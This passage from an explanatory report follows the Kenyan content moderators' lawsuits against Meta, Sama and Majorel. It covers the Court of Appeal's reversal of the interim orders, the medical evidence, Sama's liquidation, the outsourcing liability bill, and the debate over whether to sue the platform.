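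### What happened to the orders

The moderators had trouble getting paid even before June. Interim orders first made in March 2023 already protected their jobs. Muthoni (2024), in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*, reports that Mutemi told the court Sama had stopped paying them despite these orders. Sama said it was still paying those whose contracts had not expired. Meta's lawyer, Fred Ojiambo, said Meta had no contract with any of the moderators and could not be made to pay.

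Sama had also argued that it no longer had the money. Alwala put the cost of keeping the moderators until 30 April at about 22.9 million shillings. The moderators replied that she had offered no evidence for the figure, and that Meta could cover it. CorpWatch's *Kenyan Court Orders Facebook Moderation Contractor to Pay Its Workers Back Wages* says Sama refused to pay the moderators because it had no work for them. If so, the orders kept the moderators formally employed, but many of them were not paid.

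The parties tried to settle, as Ongaya had suggested, but Jacaranda FM's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings* reports that the talks collapsed in October 2023. The moderators also asked the court to hold the companies in contempt for disobeying its orders. According to JURIST's *Kenya judge dismisses contempt of court charges against Meta* (2023), they wanted the court to make Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pay 10 million shillings for each day of disobedience.

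Justice Nduma, who had returned to the case, refused in December 2023. DW quoted him as saying that the companies "did various things which they thought were lawful". Because he based his decision on what the companies believed, it is not evidence that they had paid the moderators. But it took away the moderators' main means of enforcing the orders.

The orders did delay the move to Majorel. Majorel's lawyer later told the Court of Appeal that the orders had prevented the company from doing Facebook moderation, and that the financial pressure had forced it to make more than 200 of its staff redundant in December 2023. Majorel had an interest in blaming the orders, but its account is plausible because it had hired and trained people for work it could not start.

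### Why the Court of Appeal set the ruling aside

Sama, Meta and Majorel all appealed. On 20 September 2024, the day it refused to remove Meta from the two cases, the Court of Appeal allowed all three appeals in Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024). In both decisions, the judges held that disputed facts must wait for the trial. Meta therefore could not get itself removed from the cases by denying that it employed anyone, and the moderators could not rely on a finding that it did until both sides had given their evidence.

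An interim order is meant to limit injustice while the facts are uncertain. A judge deciding whether to grant one should ask whether the applicant has a good case at first sight, whether damages would be an inadequate remedy and, where there is doubt, which side would suffer more. The appeal judges thought Ongaya had gone far beyond this and wrote that he was "actually writing a final judgment".

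They set aside the ruling "in its entirety". That removed the findings that Meta was the principal employer and Sama its agent, that the companies had no valid reason for the redundancy, and that moderation had made some moderators ill. It also removed Ongaya's conclusion that the jobs were indefinite. He had inferred this from the promise of a yearly air ticket, although Sama's induction slides described one-year contracts and a letter extending one moderator's contract gave an end date of 5 April 2023.

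Mutemi defended the findings by arguing that they were only observations, since none appeared in the orders, and so could not be appealed. The judges agreed that the findings were not in the orders but thought they could still prejudice the trial. They accepted her argument in one respect and refused to hear the complaints about the affidavits that Ongaya had struck out.

The judges criticised the extension of contracts as a "blanket order" that covered any contract due to expire, even though the validity of those contracts was still in dispute. The orders on medical care and immigration required the companies to do something new, which a court should order before trial only in exceptional circumstances. The judges also criticised the review of labour law, though they mistakenly wrote that Ongaya had told the companies to carry it out.

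Mutemi's broader argument was that Article 23 of the constitution lets a court devise whatever remedy is needed to protect a threatened right. The judges called this "attractive" but said Article 23 did not give courts unlimited power, because the companies also had a right to a fair trial. A constitutional petition can justify longer interim protection, as the same judges accepted in the jurisdiction appeal, but courts must still meet the same standard of fairness when they grant it.

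The Court of Appeal replaced the ruling with an order dismissing the moderators' application of March 2023, and left each side to pay its own costs of the appeal. This ended all the interim orders, including those against blacklisting and retaliation, in which the judges had found no specific fault. The Employment Act still protects the moderators from discrimination in hiring and from punishment for bringing a genuine complaint. The judges did not hold that Sama was the only employer or that the redundancy was lawful, and the moderators can make all their arguments again at trial.

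### The medical evidence

The finding that moderation had made people ill rested on very little medical evidence. Sama's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that the moderators had produced only one medical report, for a case of insomnia. The patient was Lemma, whom Pius Kigamwa, a psychiatrist, had diagnosed in October 2021. He recommended day shifts while she recovered and, by her account, linked the insomnia to her changing hours of sleep. That cause is work-related, but it is weak evidence of the effect of watching violent videos.

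Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who reviewed posts about the Ethiopian war, said in sworn testimony that she once stood up and screamed while watching a killing on live video. The team leader, alerted by a colleague, sent her to a counsellor. She said the counsellors mostly nodded and listened, and were neither psychiatrists nor psychologists. Sama answered that its counsellors were qualified and available day and night, and that its insurance covered mental health treatment up to 1 million shillings for inpatients and 50,000 for outpatients. The moderators said the outpatient limit was too low to pay for psychiatric care.

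Sama also said moderators could blur images, mute videos or view them in black and white. The moderators replied that blurring slowed them down and caused mistakes, and that they lost marks for both. Protective tools are of little use if performance targets discourage people from using them, which matters for Meta's liability as well as Sama's.

Much more medical evidence appeared in 2024. Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026), a brief and second-hand account, reports that a lawsuit alleged severe post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety among 140 former Sama moderators. If psychiatrists examined each of them, the objection that the moderators had only one medical report would no longer hold. The diagnoses would still not show how common these illnesses were in the whole office, because people who are ill have more reason to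 sue and be assessed. The court would also need to separate the effects of the work from those of losing a job, living without pay and, for some, fleeing a war. The diagnoses would not establish whether Meta or Sama is responsible.

### The position in December 2026

The current state of the redundancy case is hard to establish. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Sama News & Updates*, a list of headlines, includes the April report of a ruling for 187 former moderators but does not explain what the court decided. The ruling seems to be in the redundancy case, since the heading of the 2024 appeal also lists 187 respondents, though three of those were companies.

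Later reports make it unlikely that the dispute is over. In November 2026 Ngugi still described the legal fight as a test of whether Meta can avoid responsibility for workers it never formally employed. That month Nabiswa wrote in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers were seeking accountability. There could still have been a judgment in April that the companies have appealed or not yet paid. It is also unclear whether the Motaung case has a trial date.

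How much the moderators would receive if they won is also uncertain. The fixed sums in their petition come to about 9.3 billion shillings for 183 people, or roughly $82 million at the early 2022 exchange rate, before back pay and treatment. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* repeats a much higher figure of $1.6 billion. Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that the moderators were seeking 1 million shillings each, but that matches only the petition's smallest fixed sum, which is for moderators whom Majorel turned away.

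The 30 former moderators whose suit became public in August 2026 are seeking more than twice those fixed sums per person. In Muthoni's report, a worker identified as MAE accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not obey. A court has yet to test these new allegations.

Sama may be unable to pay what it owes if it loses. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company was winding down and selling its assets. *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (Capital FM, 2026) had reported the planned job cuts seven months earlier. If the liquidation includes the Kenyan company, moderators with a judgment against Sama alone would have to compete with its other creditors for whatever is left. They would then have far more to gain from proving that Meta was their employer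 too.

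## What are the objections to suing the platform?

Kenya's government says lawsuits like the moderators' drive away jobs, and its allies in parliament have proposed a law that would make outsourcing firms responsible for their workers' claims. Meta and its contractors say the moderators are suing the wrong company. The strategy may also not suit the moderators themselves, who have waited years for a trial and have relied partly on a foreign nonprofit.

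### Do lawsuits drive jobs away?

President William Ruto gave the government's view at a town hall meeting in December 2024. Seeing Sama's representative in the audience, he said that people had taken the company to court and that it had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda, according to SOMO. A month earlier, Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader, had written that outsourcing already employed thousands of Kenyans and could employ millions, but that "industry players" wanted the law changed. Nation reports that the aim is to make Kenya attractive to outsourcing companies, as India and the Philippines are.

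Moderation is easy to move, so the threat to leave is credible. SOMO cites a media investigation that found Meta had moved its moderation work from Kenya to Ghana. Meta's reason is unclear, but Motaung's case alone probably did not cause the move. Eight months after he sued, Meta was still planning to replace Sama with another contractor in Kenya, Majorel. The interim orders in the redundancy case then blocked that plan, so they are a more likely cause.

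On 16 April 2026 Sama gave notice that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi. It told Capital FM that Meta had decided to end a large contract and that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. Sama attributed the layoffs to Meta's decision, not to the lawsuits, and it is unclear why Meta made it. A month earlier, the Oversight Lab had asked for an investigation of Meta's camera glasses, after the reports about what Sama's labellers were watching. That episode could have influenced Meta too, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

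When Perrigo reported Sama's liquidation in November, the company blamed lawsuits. By then it had lost a contract that supported a significant part of its Nairobi operations, so the lawsuits can hardly be the whole explanation.

Mutemi acknowledges that companies leave. She told SOMO that Meta's message is "if you dare to hold us accountable, we will just move", and that governments are now scared because they have seen it happen. If a country stops enforcing its labour law whenever an employer threatens to leave, employers can escape that law by making the threat, without needing a defence in court.

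Companies also make threats they don't carry out. When Kenya proposed capping the commission that ride-hailing companies take from drivers, Uber and Bolt warned that the country would lose "tens of thousands of economic opportunities". Uber stayed and said it would comply with a slightly higher cap. But Uber needs drivers in Kenya to carry passengers there, whereas Meta can have people in Ghana review Kenyan posts.

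The government's objection therefore has some force. A successful case could compensate people who have already lost their jobs but leave fewer jobs for future applicants. But the objection is no reason to think the moderators' claims are wrong, and Meta would gain much less by moving if courts in other African countries were also willing to hold it responsible.

### The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill

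Cheruiyot's bill appeared on 11 November 2024, less than two months after the Court of Appeal allowed the cases against Meta to continue. The government had promised similar legislation before that judgment. SOMO reports that at a March 2024 event with Meta's policy chief, Nick Clegg, Ruto thanked Meta for considering Kenya for outsourced work and said "we are reworking the legislation". Both of the moderators' cases were under way by then.

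Mzalendo, a website that tracks parliament, publishes the bill's text in *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024*. Clause 10 would add outsourced staff, whether remote or on site, to the Employment Act's definition of an employee. Clause 11 would make an outsourcing firm answer any claim its staff bring over their employment contracts. The firm could no longer defend itself by saying that another company had benefited from the work. Most of the bill's 24 clauses deal with other matters, such as foreign investment, land and counterfeit goods.

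SOMO concludes that workers could still sue Sama but not Meta. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*, also say the change would in effect free Meta from legal responsibility. The text as introduced does not go that far. It removes a defence from the outsourcing firm, but it does not make the firm solely responsible or bar claims against the client. An "employer" would still include an employer's agent, and Justice Ongaya had used that idea to connect Meta to contracts that Sama signed. The moderators also rely mainly on the constitution, which an ordinary Act cannot override. Meta would probably argue that parliament had chosen who should answer for outsourced workers, and a judge might agree, so the clause would make the moderators' case harder to win, though not impossible.

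Oddly, Sama's complaints to the president led to a clause that makes Sama easier to sue. A commercial lawyer quoted in TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* thought the rigid liability could put off large outsourcing companies, although it might also curb exploitation. The clause makes more sense as reassurance for those companies' clients, who might send more work to Kenya if they expected a contractor to deal with any claims.

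Cheruiyot says that the bill would not undermine workers' rights because Kenyan labour law would still apply, according to The Standard's *Fury erupts over Bill silencing tech workers' rights*. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, presented the bill on 30 June 2026 as a way to recognise remote workers. He said that the present Act assumes an appointment letter and a physical place of work, according to a report carried by allAfrica. That is a good reason for clause 10, but it does not explain why clause 11 should make the outsourcing firm answer every claim. A claim against an outsourcing firm might be worth little, as Sama's liquidation shows.

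### Has the bill become law?

Ruto told Sama on 9 December 2024 that "we have changed the law" and that nobody would take it to court again. But Parliament had not passed Cheruiyot's bill, which had its first reading in the Senate only in March 2025. Ruto may have been thinking of a different Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, which the National Assembly had passed five days earlier and he signed two days later. That bill amended banking law, among other things, according to Orbitax.

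There is no sign that the clause on outsourcing firms in Cheruiyot's bill has become law. The Senate gave the bill its third reading in August 2025, and the National Assembly passed it on 19 August 2026. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Bills Tracker, 2026* shows that it then had to return to the Senate for reconsideration. Ruto signed six bills on 26 November, but allAfrica reports that all six were National Assembly bills, and Cheruiyot's began in the Senate. It is unclear what the National Assembly changed, though Otieno and colleagues' account of the August vote suggests that the clause survived.

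The bill as introduced has no provision on pending cases. Courts generally presume that a new law does not take away existing rights unless parliament clearly says so. The moderators could therefore argue that the law in force in 2022 and 2023 still governs their claims, unless an amendment provides otherwise.

Mutemi calls the bill "legislative capture" because, in her account, it began with a court case and a president's promise rather than with members of parliament. There is good evidence that outsourcing firms asked for it. Cheruiyot described the change as "their ask to us as a country", and Ruto said that Sama's people had "really bothered" him. The evidence that Meta did so is weaker. Tech workers who challenged the bill accused both Meta and Sama of lobbying for it, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, but Meta has denied advocating for it. SOMO suggests that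 Meta may never have needed to lobby, since its contractors were already making the case.

That challenge reached the High Court in September 2025. The Oversight Lab and 35 other petitioners, including moderators and ride-hailing drivers, asked the court to stop the bill, arguing that the Senate had not properly consulted the public. They said they had submitted comments that senators never meaningfully considered. The Senate called the petition speculative, Wanjiku (2025) reported in *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms’ immunity law*.

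Justice Bahati Mwamuye agreed with the Senate. *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill* (Lawi, 2026) reports that he dismissed the petition as premature because a bill is not yet law and the National Assembly could still amend or reject it. He did not decide whether the Senate had consulted enough or whether the clause was constitutional, and he said the court would remain available if a violation occurred later. The petitioners could therefore try again if Ruto signed the bill.

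The bill is evidence that suing a platform can provoke a law in its favour, and the moderators had not won when Cheruiyot proposed it. But if they had never sued, Meta would have been just as safe as its critics fear the bill would make it.

### The cost of delay

Motaung sued in May 2022, and in March 2026 both labour cases were still awaiting trial, leaving the moderators without the compensation they are seeking. The Court of Appeal has also set aside the 2023 orders that protected the foreign moderators' immigration status and required the companies to provide medical care. A moderator who is ill, out of work and without a permit may need money now more than a landmark judgment.

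Meta caused much of the delay by arguing that it should not be in the cases. Motaung's side also lost most of a year by not asking at the start for permission to serve Meta abroad, and the labour court postponed rulings in February 2026, 17 months after the appeal judgment.

A case against Sama alone would probably have been quicker. Sama was in Kenya and accepted that it was Motaung's employer, so there would have been much less to argue about before a trial. If moderators had won against Sama in, say, 2024, they might have collected their money before the company went into liquidation, though probably far less than they are now asking for. The redundancy petition includes a year's gross pay, about 720,000 shillings for a typical foreign moderator, but its fixed sums come to 51 million.

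A settlement could also be quicker than a trial, and Meta has agreed to one before. *How Lawsuits In Kenya Seek to Hold Meta Accountable* (Barrett, 2025) describes an $85 million deal with more than 10,000 outsourced moderators in the United States, which a California judge approved in July 2021. It included $52 million for mental health treatment and other payments, and Meta promised safer working conditions without admitting wrongdoing. The $52 million comes to less than $5,200 per moderator, little more than 1% of the fixed sums in the Kenyan petition. A similar deal in Kenya would pay the moderators sooner, but they would give up most of what they are asking for, as well as a ruling that other workers could use.

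### Is Meta the wrong target?

Meta denies employing the moderators, and Sama says they were its own employees. A practical argument for holding Sama responsible is that its managers ran the office, hired the counsellors and usually set the time targets. If the firm named on the contract were the one held responsible, workers would also know whom to sue and would avoid years of argument about foreign companies.

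The reply is that an outsourcing firm can only offer what its client pays for. Barrett, a researcher on business and human rights at New York University, argues that outsourcing saves Meta an enormous amount of money and encourages its executives to see moderation as someone else's problem. He thinks platforms should employ moderators directly. Barrett let Mutemi submit his 2020 report on moderation to the Kenyan court, but says he has no other involvement in the dispute. The Oversight Lab made a similar complaint in November 2026, when Ngugi said the present system leaves workers "chasing a contractor".

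Many suppliers depend on one large customer, and that does not make the customer their workers' employer. In April 2026 Meta ended one contract, Sama could not persuade it to reconsider, and more than a thousand people were to lose their jobs. Meta could therefore decide whether there was any work, but to win, the moderators also need evidence that it controlled how they worked. They have sued Sama too in both cases, so they do not have to choose between the two companies unless the court makes them.

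Majorel's objection concerns people outside the lawsuit. The company made staff redundant in 2023 and says the interim orders were the cause. Those workers had done nothing to Sama's moderators, but they seem to have lost their jobs because the orders protected the moderators' jobs. The orders did let Meta move the work if the existing moderators kept their jobs, but Majorel might still have had more people than it needed.

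### Who sets the priorities?

Lawyers who bring a case to change an industry may want something different from the people they represent. A moderator might accept a confidential payment that would give campaigners no precedent to use. The risk of such a conflict is greater when the campaigner is a nonprofit in London that raises its own money and does not say who would pay if the moderators lost.

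There is no evidence that Foxglove or Mutemi has put setting a precedent before the clients' interests. The moderators' side tried to settle in 2023, which would be unlikely if the plan were to insist on a judgment. Foxglove's publicity is easier to criticise. Foxglove presented Ongaya's provisional findings as final, and moderators deciding whether to accept an offer or keep litigating needed a more cautious account. But publicity can also help clients. Barrett suggests that Meta was more willing to settle in the United States partly because it faced more coverage there.

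The workers have also done more than follow Foxglove. They organised their own union, and tech workers in Kenya put their names to the challenge against Cheruiyot's bill. James Oyange, the union committee's secretary, told Otieno and colleagues that the government had sided with big technology companies and "left us on our own" (translated from their Italian text).

As an organiser, however, Oyange does not speak for everyone. Nearly 80 of the 260 moderators Sama made redundant are not among the petitioners, and some may have preferred Sama's redundancy package to a long case. Workers in related jobs have also made different demands about the bill. The Oversight Lab's petition asked the court to stop it, whereas Kipruto's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* reports that gig workers wanted the government to amend three clauses. The two demands are compatible, but asking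 for amendments means accepting that some of the bill will pass.

### Regulation and collective bargaining

Regulation could protect all outsourced workers without requiring each of them to prove who their employer was. A law could make the client and the contractor jointly responsible for pay and medical care, or require the client to guarantee the contractor's debts to its staff. Parliament would have to support such a law, and Cheruiyot's bill would move the law in the opposite direction.

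Regulation gave Kenya's ride-hailing drivers a useful cap on commissions, but winning it took years and repeated strikes, and they may need a court to enforce it. Drivers began a wave of strikes over pay and commissions in July 2019, when Uber was taking 25% of each fare and Bolt 20%. The transport regulator proposed a cap of 15%. After the companies lobbied against it, the final rules of 2022 set the cap at 18%. Uber then went to court to block the rules, but withdrew the case soon after drivers went on strike again. In November 2025 the Transport Workers Union of Kenya told Uber and Bolt that it planned to sue them for allegedly charging more than the cap.

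Collective bargaining would give moderators more say over priorities than a lawsuit run by lawyers. It might have worked for matters that Sama controlled, such as night shifts or the quality of counselling. Pay was harder, because Sama could not easily raise it without more money from Meta. In 2019 Motaung planned to overcome this by threatening a stoppage that Facebook would notice, but Sama dismissed him before anyone could find out whether it would work. Foreign moderators were also in a weaker position than Uber drivers, since losing the job could mean losing the right to live in Kenya.

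A union also needs an employer to bargain with. The moderators' union has struggled to register, and Sama is now winding down. If the labour court decided that Meta was also their employer, moderators would have a much stronger claim to negotiate with the company that pays for the work.
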